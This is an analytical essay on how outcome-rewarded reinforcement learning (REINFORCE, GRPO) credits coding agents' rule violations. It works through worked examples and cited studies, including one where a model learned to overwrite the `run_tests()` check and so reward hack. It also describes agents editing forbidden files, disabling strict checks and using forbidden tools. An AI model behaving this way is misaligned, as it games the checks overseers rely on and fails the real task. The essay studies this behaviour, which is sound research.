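# How outcome-rewarded training credits rule violations that help and rule violations that do not

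## How one score at the end becomes credit for every token

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task, a program or a person scores the attempt, and an update to the model's parameters makes better-scoring behaviour more likely. Developers of large language models use it after the initial training on text, especially for tasks whose results a program can check, such as mathematics problems with a known answer or software bugs with a test suite. One complete attempt, from the prompt to the final state, is called a rollout (many papers write "trajectory"). An outcome reward is a single score given after the rollout, usually 1 for success and 0 for failure, regardless of how the model reached the result.

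Suppose a developer asks a coding agent, a language model that can read files, edit them and run commands, to repair a date parser without editing `settings.toml`, the project's configuration file. The agent reads some code, changes some of it, runs a few tests and submits. A hidden test suite then runs on the result, and the reward is 1 if every test passes and 0 otherwise. No test checks whether the agent edited `settings.toml`. Editing it would be a constraint violation, which is an action that breaks a rule the model received or that people expect it to follow, and that the outcome reward does not check.

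This is close to how developers train such agents now. Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *CodeLift*, call the pass-all-tests reward "a standard recipe for training software engineering agents". Their formula multiplies together the 0-or-1 results of the individual tests, each run on the final state of the repository, so one failed test makes the reward zero, and how the agent reached that state does not affect the reward. In *Li²SAO* (2026), the scoring program opens a fresh container, resets the repository, applies the agent's changes, restores the protected test files and runs the tests. The reward is 1 only if the tests that used to fail now pass and the tests that used to pass still do. If the agent edited an unprotected configuration file, that edit is applied with its other changes and is present when the tests run.

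Coding agents break rules of this sort. In *ANCHOR*, Zhu, Lei and colleagues (2026) gave agents 358 repository tasks with explicit engineering rules, including limits on which files to modify. The best system, Claude Opus 4.8 running in the Cline coding tool, met 70.1% of the individual rules but met every item on the checklist in only 19.0% of tasks. In *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR*, Do, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) tested agents built on models from 2025 and found that one combination of agent and model modified unrelated files in 21.5% of file-management runs. Neither benchmark traces the violations to training, so these figures show only that violations are common enough for a training process to encounter.

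### REINFORCE: one number times many gradients

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step it computes a probability for every possible next token, given its context (everything it has seen and written so far), and draws one according to those probabilities. The edit to `settings.toml` is a sequence of tokens that spell out a command, a file name and some new contents. Whether the agent makes that edit more often after training depends on how the update changes the probabilities of those tokens.

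The ancestor of the update rules in use today is REINFORCE, which Williams (1992), in *Simple Statistical Gradient-Following Algorithms for Connectionist Reinforcement Learning*, worked out for networks of units that produce random outputs. For a language model and a single rollout of $T$ tokens, the rule computes

$$\hat g = (R - b)\sum_{t=1}^{T} \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid c_t)$$

and moves the parameters $\theta$ a small step in the direction $\hat g$. Here $y_t$ is the token at step $t$, $c_t$ is the context at that step, and $\pi_\theta(y_t \mid c_t)$ is the probability the model gave that token. The gradient term is the direction in parameter space that raises the token's log-probability fastest. $R$ is the reward. The baseline $b$ is a reference value, such as the average reward, and the difference $R - b$ is the advantage.

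The advantage multiplies each token's gradient. In the modern version of the rule, as *DRACO* (2026) describes it, a positive advantage makes the token more likely in its context, a negative one makes it less likely, and zero leaves it unchanged. The probabilities in a context sum to one, so making one token more likely takes probability away from the alternatives. Updates in other contexts can also change these probabilities, because all contexts share the same parameters.

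The sum includes only the model's own tokens. Shen, Luo and colleagues (2026) show why in *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization*. The probability of a whole rollout is the product of the probabilities of the model's choices and of the environment's responses. Given the model's choices, the response probabilities do not depend on $\theta$, so their gradient is zero. The output of a test run, for example, enters the agent's context and influences what it writes next, but gets no credit itself.

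Williams proved that the average update never points against the direction that raises expected reward, provided the baseline does not depend on the output the network sampled. But a single rollout can, and often will, push a particular token the wrong way. Williams also described the case relevant here, in which an episode lasts several steps and a single reward at the end multiplies the sum over all the steps. Spreading one score over every earlier step has therefore been part of the method from the start.

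### GRPO and the shared advantage

REINFORCE leaves the choice of baseline open. For some years the usual answer for language models was Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), which trains a second network, the critic, to predict from each context how much reward is still to come. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO, to get rid of the critic. A critic is typically about as large as the model itself, and it is hard to make its predictions accurate at every token when only the last token carries a score. GRPO instead samples a group of $G$ rollouts for the same prompt and uses their average reward as the baseline:

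$$A_i = R_i - \frac{1}{G}\sum_{j=1}^{G} R_j$$

The original method then divides $A_i$ by the standard deviation of the group's rewards and assigns the result to every token of rollout $i$. The experiments in *DeepSeekMath* used groups of 64 rollouts.

Dividing by the standard deviation is optional. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) argues that the division puts extra weight on questions the model almost always or almost never gets right, and proposes a variant, Dr. GRPO, that keeps only the reward minus the group mean. The division doesn't affect which tokens go up and which go down, because the standard deviation is one positive number for the whole group, so dividing by it can't change an advantage's sign. Some related methods leave a rollout's own reward out of its baseline. This can't change the sign either, because it only multiplies every advantage in the group by $G/(G-1)$.

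If all the rollouts in a group succeed, or all fail, every reward equals the mean and every advantage is zero, so the group contributes nothing to the update, whatever its rollouts contain.

GRPO gives every token in a rollout the same advantage. Mishra, Chakraborty and Kapusuzoglu (2026) derive this as a theorem in *On the Policy Gradient Foundations of Group Relative Policy Optimization*. The return at position $t$ is the sum of all rewards from that position onward. If the only nonzero reward comes at the end and rewards are not discounted, that sum is $R_i$ at every position. The baseline is one number computed from the group, so it is also the same at every position. The advantage is the return minus the baseline and therefore does not depend on $t$.

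The proof depends on the shared baseline, because a reward that comes only at the end does not by itself make credit uniform. With a critic that predicts success from each context, the advantage becomes $R_i - V(c_t)$, where $V(c_t)$ is the prediction, and this varies along the rollout. Methods that give each step its own credit use this kind of variation. Plain GRPO does not, so it can credit a good rollout over a bad one but cannot credit a decisive step over filler within the same rollout.

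In outcome-rewarded training, a coding agent gets one score for a long series of actions. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026), a survey of credit assignment (working out which actions caused an outcome), cites a software-engineering set-up in which agents averaged about 64 turns and 131,000 tokens per rollout. Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in October 2025 that in attempts that reach the right answer, "every single token gets upweighted", including those spent on wrong turns. *TACO* (2026) makes the same point about tool calls. A call becomes more likely whenever the rollout ends correctly, whether or not the call contributed, and a correct call becomes less likely when a later one spoils the answer.

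### Four rollouts by hand

Suppose GRPO samples four rollouts of the date-parser task. To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose also that the agent decides at its first step whether to open `settings.toml` and switch on debug logging, so all four rollouts face the choice in the same context. The tests do not check the logs. Two rollouts succeed and two fail, and one success and one failure contain the forbidden edit.

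| Rollout | First step | What follows | Reward | Advantage | Push on the forbidden edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | edits `settings.toml` | finds the bug and repairs it | 1 | +0.5 | more likely |
| B | leaves it alone | searches the wrong module for a while, then repairs the bug | 1 | +0.5 | less likely |
| C | edits `settings.toml` | repairs the parser but breaks another test | 0 | −0.5 | less likely |
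| D | leaves it alone | diagnoses the bug correctly, then makes a typing error in the repair | 0 | −0.5 | more likely |

The mean reward is 2/4 = 0.5, so each success gets an advantage of 1 − 0.5 = +0.5 and each failure gets 0 − 0.5 = −0.5. The standard deviation of the four rewards is also 0.5, so the optional step of dividing by it changes the advantages to +1 and −1.

In rollout A, the tokens of the repair and the forbidden edit both become more likely, by the same multiplier. In B, the useless search becomes more likely along with the repair. C's edit becomes less likely, and so do the good changes C made to the parser. In D, the agent obeyed the rule and understood the bug, but the update makes both the obedience and the diagnosis less likely because of a typing error many steps later.

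The last column follows from having only two options at the first step. Crediting B for leaving the file alone lowers the probability of editing it, and penalising D for the same choice raises it. So all four rollouts affect the probability of the edit, including the two that never made it. The effects can differ in size, because the gradient of a log-probability depends on how likely the choice already was. Four rollouts are also a small sample, and another draw could easily have put both edits in successful rollouts, or both in failures.

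### Three kinds of violation

The edit in the table did nothing for the tests. Other edits to the same file might, and the reward treats them alike only in the sense that it checks neither. What separates them is their effect on success. Fix a context in which the agent could either violate the rule or comply. Let $q_1$ be the success rate if it violates and $q_0$ the success rate if it complies, with the current model carrying on the rollout in both cases. The effect on success is

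$$\Delta = q_1 - q_0.$$

Zhang defines causal credit in nearly the same way, as the expected difference in reward between two actions taken from the same prior state, and stresses that changing the continuation policy or the scoring program defines a different quantity. In principle, an experimenter could measure $\Delta$ by saving the agent's state just before the choice, restoring it many times, forcing each option, and comparing the rewards.

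An incidental violation has $\Delta = 0$ in its context. The example in the table is switching on debug logging. If the agent repairs the parser half the time whether logging is on or off, the edit breaks the rule but changes nothing that the score depends on.

A useful violation has $\Delta > 0$. Say `settings.toml` contains an option for strict date checking, and turning it off makes a stubborn test pass without a proper repair. If complying succeeds 40% of the time and turning the option off succeeds 70% of the time, $\Delta$ is 0.3. (A violation can also lower the success rate, for instance by breaking a test that used to pass, but an outcome reward has no obvious reason to encourage those.)

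Whether a violation helps or is incidental depends as much on the scoring program as on the model. Turning off strict checking gains almost nothing for a stronger model that repairs the parser 98% of the time anyway, so for that model the edit is close to incidental. Rewriting a test to make it pass does not help the score if the scoring program restores the test files before running them, as in *Li²SAO*, but it may be the surest way to get a reward of 1 if the program leaves the agent's changes in place. Using a forbidden debugging tool can also raise $\Delta$ if it helps the agent find the bug, even when the tool is gone before scoring.

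A correlated violation is an incidental violation that is more common after some earlier choice that raises success. Suppose that in half of its rollouts the agent begins by reproducing the bug. Those rollouts succeed 70% of the time, and in 60% of them the agent also switches on debug logging to see what the parser is doing. The rollouts that don't begin by reproducing the bug succeed 30% of the time, and only 10% of them contain the logging edit. Logging makes no difference to success in either group. Yet about 64% of all rollouts with the edit succeed, compared with about 42% of those without it. Anyone who compared these two sets in a training log would conclude that the edit helps, which is why the definition of $\Delta$ holds the context fixed.

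Uniform credit gives every token in a successful rollout the same positive advantage, whether it belongs to a useless logging edit, a disabled check or the actual repair. A long training run contains so many successes that almost any violation the agent occasionally commits will appear in some of them. Why, then, does the model not learn every such violation? Karpathy called the misplaced credit "noise", which suggests that it might average out, but showing that it does requires counting rollouts B, C and D as well as A.

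## Why a violation that does not affect success gets no average push

Consider the date-parser agent at the point where it can either edit `settings.toml` or leave it alone, and suppose that a single parameter controls the choice. The parameter is a logit, written $\theta$. It can take any value, and the agent violates the rule with probability

$$p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\theta}}.$$

A logit of 0 gives $p = 0.5$, and a logit of about −2.2 gives $p = 0.1$. Language models also compute a logit for every possible next token. This toy agent differs from a real one mainly in that it chooses between two options instead of many thousands, and its parameter affects only that choice.

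Let $a = 1$ if the agent violates the rule and $a = 0$ if it complies. The gradient of the log-probability of its choice is then $a - p$, which equals $1-p$ for a violation and $-p$ for compliance. REINFORCE multiplies this by the advantage, so one rollout pushes $\theta$ in proportion to $(R-b)(a-p)$. With probability $p$ the agent violates, and its average reward is $q_1$. With probability $1-p$ it complies, and its average reward is $q_0$. The average push is therefore

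$$\mathbb{E}[(R-b)(a-p)] = p(1-p)(q_1-b) - (1-p)p(q_0-b) = p(1-p)(q_1-q_0) = p(1-p)\Delta.$$

The baseline cancels out of the average push, though it still affects how noisy the individual pushes are. The factor $p(1-p)$ is positive unless the agent always makes the same choice, so the direction of the average push depends only on $\Delta$. For an incidental violation, $\Delta = 0$, so the average push is zero whether the agent commits the violation in 1% of rollouts or in 90%.

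Differentiating the expected reward gives the same answer. The expected reward is $p\,q_1 + (1-p)\,q_0$. If $q_1 = q_0$, it does not depend on how often the agent edits the file, so its derivative with respect to $p$ is zero.

### Counting all four cases

Suppose the agent edits the file in 10% of rollouts and succeeds 60% of the time either way, and the baseline is the average reward, 0.6.

| Choice and result | Frequency | Advantage | Gradient | Push on θ | Frequency × push |
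|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| violates, succeeds | 0.06 | +0.4 | +0.9 | +0.36 | +0.0216 |
| violates, fails | 0.04 | −0.6 | +0.9 | −0.54 | −0.0216 |
| complies, succeeds | 0.54 | +0.4 | −0.1 | −0.04 | −0.0216 |
| complies, fails | 0.36 | −0.6 | −0.1 | +0.06 | +0.0216 |

The last column sums to zero. A violating success pushes the violation up by 0.36, but a violating failure pushes it down harder. Complying rollouts each have a small push, but they are nine times as common as violating ones.

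With a baseline of zero, failures contribute nothing, which makes it easier to see why the successes balance. Out of 1,000 rollouts, 60 violate and succeed, and each pushes $\theta$ up by 0.9, for a total of 54. Another 540 comply and succeed, and each pushes $\theta$ down by 0.1, also for a total of 54. The totals cancel whenever the violation has no effect on success, because violating rollouts then make up the same share of successes as of all rollouts, which here is one in ten. Complying successes are therefore nine times as common as violating ones, and each pushes $\theta$ a ninth as far.

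If the edit instead raises the success rate from 60% to 70%, the number of violating successes rises to 70, and they push up by 63 in total. The complying successes still push down by 54. The net upward push of 9 per 1,000 rollouts equals $p(1-p)\Delta = 0.09 \times 0.1$.

Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, derived a GRPO version of this result for a different pair of options, correct and incorrect written reasoning. They write $\alpha$ for the chance of a right final answer after correct reasoning and $\beta$ for the chance after incorrect reasoning. With $p$ now the probability of correct reasoning and $\sigma$ the standard deviation of the rewards, the average advantage in large groups approaches $(1-p)(\alpha-\beta)/\sigma$ for responses with correct reasoning and $-p(\alpha-\beta)/\sigma$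 for the others. Weighting each by its frequency and its gradient gives $p(1-p)(\alpha-\beta)/\sigma$, which is the formula above divided by $\sigma$. Wen and colleagues assume that $\alpha$ exceeds $\beta$ and conclude that training favours correct reasoning. The same algebra applies to any two options, and if $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are equal, both average advantages are zero.

### The model's sampling as a randomised trial

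Someone reading a training log could still find that rollouts with the edit succeed far more often than rollouts without it. Suppose half the prompts are easy and half are hard. On easy prompts, the agent succeeds 90% of the time and edits the file in 30% of rollouts. On hard prompts, it succeeds 30% of the time and edits the file in 5% of rollouts. The edit doesn't affect success on either kind of prompt. But across all prompts, 81% of edited rollouts succeed, compared with 55% of unedited ones.

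The gap produces no expected push on the edit. On an easy prompt, the agent's edited and unedited rollouts both succeed 90% of the time, so the pushes toward and away from the edit cancel on average. They also cancel on a hard prompt, where edited and unedited rollouts again succeed equally often. This holds even if one parameter controls the edit on both kinds of prompt, because its average push is then a sum of zeros. It also holds if the developer uses one baseline for every prompt. Rollouts on easy prompts then tend to get positive advantages, but the average advantage is the same with or without the edit.

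Pooled comparisons mislead in medicine too. If doctors give a drug mostly to patients who are already recovering, the drug will look effective. Researchers solve this by assigning the drug at random. In reinforcement learning, sampling is the random assignment, since the context fixes the probabilities and chance then picks the token. Any information the model has about how easy a prompt is comes from the context, which is the same for both options. So two rollouts that split at this point split by chance, and any systematic difference in their later success is an effect of the choice, including indirect effects such as an edit changing which file the agent opens next.

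The advantage function is the expected reward after an action minus the expected reward in the same context before the model chose. *Direct Advantage Estimation* (Pan, Gürtler and colleagues, 2021) showed that it can be interpreted as a causal effect. For the yes-or-no edit, it equals $(1-p)\Delta$ for violating and $-p\Delta$ for complying, where $p$ is the probability of violating and $\Delta$ is the expected reward for violating minus the expected reward for complying. GRPO does not compute this function for each step, but its updates follow it on average.

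The comparison works only if the agent sometimes edits the file and sometimes doesn't in the same context. Otherwise, no rollout shows what the other choice would have led to. The sampled tokens must also come from the same probabilities that the update differentiates, and the update must weight them evenly. Practical training systems often relax these conditions. An earlier choice that raises success is already part of the context when the agent reaches the edit, so it creates no expected push through the edit's own logit. It can still affect the edit's probability if the two choices share parameters.

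### One rollout and the average of many

Several papers seem to contradict this result because they describe uniform credit within a single successful rollout. Mishra and colleagues write that all the tokens in a successful rollout, including filler, are "reinforced equally", and *TACO* describes redundant tool calls in much the same way. Both descriptions are accurate for that rollout but not for the average update, which also includes failures containing the same filler and successes without it.

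In the example Karpathy gave Patel, three out of a hundred attempts at a mathematics problem reach the right answer. Suppose one of the three includes a pointless detour, and so do 32 of the 97 failures. The average reward is 0.03, so the successful attempt with the detour gets an advantage of +0.97, and the 32 failed ones get −0.03 each, or −0.96 in total. The failures therefore cancel nearly all of the credit that worried Karpathy within the same batch. The remaining +0.01 arises because the detour is slightly more common among the successes than among the failures, and in another batch the remainder could as easily be negative.

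*Not All Reasoning Generalizes* (Pang and Wang, 2026) proves a version of this for every token in a response. Each token may raise or lower the model's probability of eventually succeeding, and the paper shows that the average policy gradient credits the token with exactly that change. With large groups, GRPO's average gradient is the same apart from division by the standard deviation of the rewards, even though GRPO gives every token in a rollout the same score. An incidental edit does not change the probability of success, so its average credit is zero.

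The proof splits the final reward into two parts: its average given the context and the chosen token, and a remainder that depends on what happens afterwards. The remainder averages to zero, so it drops out of the expected gradient. The average reward for the context also drops out, as a baseline. This leaves what Yu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Reconciling Conflicting Signals in LLM Post-Training*, call the true token advantage, which is how much a token changes expected reward compared with the model's average choice at that point. The argument does not require large groups. *Hindsight-Privileged RLVR* (2026) notes that even a single rollout gives an unbiased estimate of the gradient (one that is right on average) if the baseline is fixed before sampling.

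Pang and Wang also tested whether outcome rewards favour steps that contribute more to success. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model to find digit strings that a given function turns into a given output. The model could work backwards through the function (derivation) or guess whole strings one after another (enumeration), and the reward checked only the answers. The trained model used derivation 85% of the time on problems like those in training, but less than 50% of the time on three of the four harder test sets. When they repeated the training with the token limit cut from 8,000 to 5,000, which allows fewer guesses, the model used derivation more often on the harder problems. Adding constraints on the digits had the same effect. The formula predicts these results if the changes made derivation contribute more to success. The evidence is indirect because both changes also made the problems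 harder, and they measured how often the model used each strategy, not how much each strategy raised its chance of success.

### How far chance can move an incidental habit

Karpathy's word "noise" still describes well what happens to an individual token. Li, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome-Grounded Advantage Reshaping for Fine-Grained Credit Assignment in Mathematical Reasoning*, model the advantage of a whole rollout as a sum of contributions from its tokens. The update for one token then has two parts. The first is the token's own contribution multiplied by its gradient. The second, which they call aliased credit, is the sum of the other tokens' contributions multiplied by the same gradient. In a long rollout, the second part can vary far more than the first.

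For an incidental edit, the first part is zero and the whole update is aliased credit. Li and colleagues prove that the expected square of such an update is positive, so the token's probability keeps changing. The average update is still zero because contributions from before the edit belong to the context and cancel like a baseline, and contributions from after it are the same on average whichever option the agent took. The blog post *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026) argues that a rollout provides only one bit of information but "that bit is all signal", because it concerns what the developer wants. This is a fair point about the task as a whole, but for a debug-logging edit that has no effect on success, the bit is entirely noise.

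One of Li and colleagues' control experiments suggests that training still works with a good deal of this noise. They multiplied each token's advantage by a random number between 0 and 1. These numbers don't depend on which tokens mattered, so they shrink the average push without favouring or disfavouring any particular token. With random weights, a 7-billion-parameter model averaged 51.1% accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks, against 51.3% with ordinary GRPO. A version of the model specialised in mathematics averaged 56.8% with random weights and 57.3% with ordinary GRPO.

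The size of the drift can be worked out for the single logit. With the baseline at the average success rate $\mu$, the push from one rollout has mean zero and standard deviation $\sqrt{p(1-p)\mu(1-\mu)}$, which is about 0.15 in the four-case example. Let $\eta$ be the step size, the number that multiplies each push before it changes $\theta$. If the agent faces the choice in $n$ rollouts, the logit takes a random walk, and its typical distance from the start is

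$$\eta\sqrt{n\,p(1-p)\,\mu(1-\mu)}.$$

A violation that does affect success moves the logit by about $\eta\,n\,p(1-p)\Delta$ on top of this. Both expressions treat $p$ as roughly constant. The random part grows with the square root of $n$ and the real effect grows with $n$, so the real effect eventually becomes larger.

With a step size of 0.01, an incidental violation typically drifts by 0.015 in 100 rollouts and by 0.15 in 10,000. A drift of 0.15 would take the edit from 10% of rollouts to somewhere near 9% or 11%. A violation that raises success by ten percentage points moves by only 0.009 in the first 100 rollouts, less than the noise. After 10,000 it has moved by at least 0.9. (The true figure is larger, because the push strengthens as the violation becomes commoner.) The two curves cross at roughly

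$$n \approx \frac{\mu(1-\mu)}{p(1-p)\Delta^2},$$

which is about 270 rollouts here, and about 2,400 if the agent starts out violating only 1% of the time.

Drift therefore matters most in short training runs, where there are too few rollouts for real effects to exceed it. Large steps make it worse. If a developer makes the steps ten times smaller and takes ten times as many, a real effect moves the logit just as far, but the random part shrinks by a factor of about three. Drift also matters more in rare contexts, because $n$ counts only the rollouts in which the agent faces the choice. If `settings.toml` comes up once in a thousand rollouts, a run of a million rollouts contains only a thousand comparisons. The direct updates in that context will be small, and chance may account for most of them.

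In the extreme case, the reward ignores the response altogether, so no choice affects it. Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Probe with Participation Trophies*, trained models with GRPO on rewards decided by a coin flip. They prove that the expected gradient is zero under such rewards but its variance is not. One checkpoint of OLMo-2, an open 7-billion-parameter model, started with 13.5% accuracy on arithmetic problems. After 500 updates, four of the eight runs from it still ended between 59.0% and 77.5%, and the average gain over all eight was 26.8 points. Other checkpoints from the same stage of training sometimes lost accuracy on average, by 11.8 points in the worst case.

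Mao and colleagues point out that a zero-mean gradient can still change the average probability of a behaviour, because probability is a curved function of the parameters. Suppose the single logit starts at the value that gives $p = 0.1$, then drifts up by one unit in half of all training runs and down by one unit in the other half. The first half end with violations in 23% of rollouts and the second half in 4%, for an average of nearly 14%. This increase has nothing to do with success, and it is negligible for small drifts. With a drift of 0.15 in either direction, the average rises only from 10% to about 10.1%.

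How far chance moves a model also depends on what the model already does. Mao and colleagues replaced the arithmetic questions with random tokens but kept the instruction to solve a mathematics problem, and accuracy in one run rose from 20.5% to 68.5%. Without the instruction, accuracy stayed between 14.5% and 23% in all 32 runs. These experiments measured arithmetic accuracy under a meaningless reward, so they can't be used to estimate the rate at which coding agents would pick up useless rule violations. But they show that a single training run can change a model a lot even when the average push is zero.

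### No pressure to comply

Because an incidental violation gets no average push, outcome rewards also do nothing to remove one that the agent already commits. Suppose the agent learned from its initial training data to switch on debug logging whenever it works on a bug, and now edits `settings.toml` in 90% of rollouts. The average push at $p = 0.9$ is zero, just as it was at $p = 0.1$. The agent can keep improving at repairing date parsers while breaking the rule as often as before.

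Outcome rewards also give a model no incentive to fix bad reasoning that does not affect its answer, though bad reasoning is not itself a rule violation. *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (2026) measured how much models' final answers depended on the reasoning they wrote first. On some tasks, cutting the reasoning short left the answers essentially unchanged. Training on outcome rewards did not generally make the reasoning more important to the answer, and the proposed explanation is that the models could solve many of the tasks without writing any reasoning. This is consistent with the result of Wen and colleagues, whose proof assumes that correct reasoning raises the chance of a correct answer. When it doesn't, accuracy can rise without any change in the reasoning.

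Redundant tool calls may be another case. *TACO* notes that image-analysis agents trained almost entirely on outcome rewards tend to call their tools too often, and attributes this to credit that covers the whole rollout. On average, that credit should make a call that doesn't affect the answer neither more nor less likely, so it should not push a model that begins training with the habit to drop it.

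An incidental habit can still change as a side effect of other learning. When a context offers many options, the update may raise the probability of one way of complying at the expense of another. Because the probabilities must sum to one, the probability of the violation can then rise or fall too. Also, few violations have an effect of exactly zero. The debug-logging edit uses a few tokens, so it might occasionally make the agent run out before it finishes the repair. In that case, $\Delta$ is slightly negative and the average push is towards compliance. But if the edit lowers the success rate by a tenth of a percentage point, the push takes about 2.7 million rollouts in that context to outweigh the drift, and few developers will run that many for one configuration file.

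## How a violation that raises success is discovered and grows

Turning off strict date checking in `settings.toml` is a useful violation, with $\Delta = 0.3$ in the earlier example. Its average push, $p(1-p)\Delta$, stays positive as long as the edit keeps helping. How soon the edit becomes common depends heavily on how often the agent made it before training began.

### A long wait and a sudden rise

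The push acts on the logit $\theta$, and a small step in $\theta$ changes the probability $p$ by $p(1-p)$ times that step. If $\eta$ is the step size and $n$ counts the rollouts in which the agent faces the choice, then on average

$$\frac{dp}{dn} = \eta\,\Delta\,p^2(1-p)^2.$$

When $p$ is small, this is close to $\eta\Delta p^2$, so a violation that is ten times rarer gains probability a hundred times more slowly. This is because the agent has a tenth as many successes to learn from, and the same change in the logit changes the probability by a tenth as much.

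Solving the equation gives the number of rollouts needed to go from a starting rate $p_0$ to 50%:

$$n_{50} = \frac{1}{\eta\Delta}\left[\frac{1}{p_0} - \frac{1}{1-p_0} + 2\ln\frac{1-p_0}{p_0}\right] \approx \frac{1}{\eta\,\Delta\,p_0} \quad \text{for small } p_0.$$

With a step size of 0.01 and a starting rate of 1%, the strict-checking edit needs about 36,000 rollouts to reach a rate of 50%. The rise from 1% to 2% takes nearly half of them, while the rise from 10% to 50% takes only about 4,400. A developer plotting the violation rate would see an almost flat line for most of the run and then a steep rise, even though neither the task nor the reward had changed.

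*Ray Interference* (Schaul, Borsa and colleagues, 2019) derives the same squared factors for a small problem in which the right action earns 1 and the wrong one earns 0. It also shows that one factor of the success probability disappears if the model learns from labelled correct answers instead of its own samples, because the model then sees the right answer however rarely it would have produced it. In reinforcement learning, the model has to produce a behaviour before the reward can strengthen it.

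### Other growth laws

The wait is much shorter under replicator dynamics, a model from evolutionary game theory in which a strategy's share of a population grows in proportion to its current share and to how far its payoff exceeds the average. For two options whose payoffs differ by $\Delta$, the growth rate is proportional to $p(1-p)\Delta$, without the squares in the single-logit rate. A rare strategy then grows exponentially, and the time it takes to reach 50% scales with $\log(1/p_0)$. Starting at 0.1% instead of 10% makes the wait about three times as long under replicator dynamics and about 76 times as long for the single logit.

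Hennes, Morrill and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Replicator Dynamics*, traced the difference to an extra factor of the action's own probability in the ordinary policy gradient and proposed an algorithm that removes it. *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies* (2026) notes that the replicator equation also follows from natural gradient ascent, which measures a step by how much it changes the model's output probabilities rather than how far it moves the parameters. For the single logit, this means dividing the push by $p(1-p)$, so a rare choice gets as large a push as a common one.

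*Systematic Reward Hacking and Prime Sprints* (2026), from the company Prime Intellect, describes an experiment that allows a rough test of which law a language model follows. Llama 3.2 1B, a small open model, wrote stories about an ancient forest and earned a hidden reward for using one particular word, with a separate run for each word. Using the word breaks no rule, but like a useful violation, it raises the reward and nobody asked for it. The last two columns below are predictions from the two laws, scaled to match the result for "forgotten".

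| Rewarded word | Starting rate | Steps to reach 50% | Single logit | Replicator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| forgotten | 7.81% | 11 | 11 | 11 |
| midnight | 1.56% | 18 | 47 | 18 |
| ocean | 0.47% | 44 | 147 | 24 |
| copper | 0.31% | 45 | 220 | 26 |
| Tuesday | 0.16% | over 100 (47.7% at step 100) | 420 | 29 |

The replicator prediction is close for starting rates down to about 1.5%. Below that, the observed times fall between the predictions of the two laws. The comparison is loose, since some words fit a forest story better than others. The starting rates are also uncertain because all are multiples of 1 in 640, so the three lowest probably come from one, two and three occurrences.

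A large network probably follows neither law, because its parameters affect everything it writes, while the single logit affects only one choice in one context. *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (Huang, Xu and Li, 2026) models this with a coupling kernel. An update on rollout $j$ changes the log-probability of rollout $i$ by roughly $\eta A_j K_{ij}$, where $A_j$ is the advantage of rollout $j$ and $K_{ij}$ is the inner product of the two rollouts' gradients. If $K_{ij}$ is positive, success in one rollout makes the other more likely too. On a set of mathematics problems, pairs of solutions that used the same method were much more strongly coupled than pairs that used different methods. So a rare way of disabling the date check could become more likely because a more common way is succeeding, before the agent has tried the rare one often enough to learn from it directly.

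Competition from other actions can also delay the best action's growth. *On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods* (2020) gives an example with three actions. When the best action starts at 5% and an inferior one at 1%, the model is close to the best policy after 100 updates. When the two starting rates are swapped, the model first shifts towards the inferior action and needs more than 7,000 updates to move away from it. The best action starts only five times rarer, but the delay is about seventy times longer. For a coding agent, an honest repair that works fairly often might become common first, and a more reliable violation could then stay rare for a long time.

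### How many rollouts it takes to tell a useful violation from a useless one

These growth laws describe averages, and chance also moves the logit. With $\sigma^2$ for the variance of the reward, the number of rollouts at which a real effect catches up with one standard deviation of the random drift is again

$$n \approx \frac{\sigma^2}{\Delta^2\,p(1-p)}.$$

Suppose the agent uses a forbidden debugging tool in 5% of rollouts and the tool raises its success rate by two percentage points. If the agent succeeds about half the time, $\sigma^2$ is 0.25 and the formula gives about 13,000 rollouts, about 660 of them using the tool. At that point the signal is one standard deviation of the noise, so in about one training run in six the net push so far would point away from the tool. Reaching two standard deviations takes four times as many rollouts, about 53,000.

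Halving $\Delta$ quadruples the number of rollouts, while halving a small $p$ only doubles it. If the same tool raised success by 30 percentage points, the formula would give fewer than 60 rollouts, with about three uses of the tool on average. So when a violation helps a great deal, noise is a minor obstacle, and the agent mainly has to try the violation.

### A test the model could overwrite

An experiment published in December 2025 shows this growth from a barely detectable start. The same team later wrote *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*. Reward hacking means earning a high reward by exploiting a flaw in the scoring instead of doing the intended task. The experiment used Qwen 3 4B, an open model with about four billion parameters, and 992 medium and hard programming problems from the practice site LeetCode.

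The researchers told the model in the prompt that a function called `run_tests()` would evaluate its solution. They did not tell it that if its answer included a function of that name, that function would replace the real one. An answer earned 3 points if the evaluation passed, and another 0.5 for using the right code format. The researchers counted an answer as a hack only if it passed the model's own tests and failed the real ones.

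Training used GRPO for 200 steps, with 16 rollouts per prompt and 256 per step. Before training, 0.09% of answers were hacks or attempted hacks, or about one every four steps. In every run, hacking rose sharply after 80 to 100 steps. On held-out problems, the trained models hacked about 79% of the time. Another 14% of answers were correct but also tried to overwrite the tests, so about 93% of all answers contained the violation.

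The untrained model solved roughly 20% of the training problems, so if an overwrite nearly always worked, its $\Delta$ would have been close to 0.8. For an effect that large, the noise formula gives fewer than 300 rollouts, but at a starting rate of 0.09%, that many rollouts would probably contain no overwrites. The rarity of overwrites better explains the 20,000 or more rollouts before take-off, though early overwrites that failed may also have contributed.

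The researchers also trained models on the same problems with the loophole closed. An answer could still define `run_tests()`, but doing so no longer affected the reward. When they tested these models with the loophole open, the hacking rate was about 0%. These models are the natural comparison for a violation with no effect on success, and the result fits the prediction that training does not, on average, make such a violation more or less likely.

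It is a weak test of that prediction because the behaviour was so rare initially. If chance had raised the logit by a full unit, the rate would have risen only from 0.09% to about 0.24%, which would still look like zero. A push towards compliance would have been just as hard to see. The comparison does show that the growth in the other arm came from the loophole, not from 200 steps of training on programming problems. To test whether an incidental violation stays at its starting rate, an experimenter would need one that starts at 20% or 50%.

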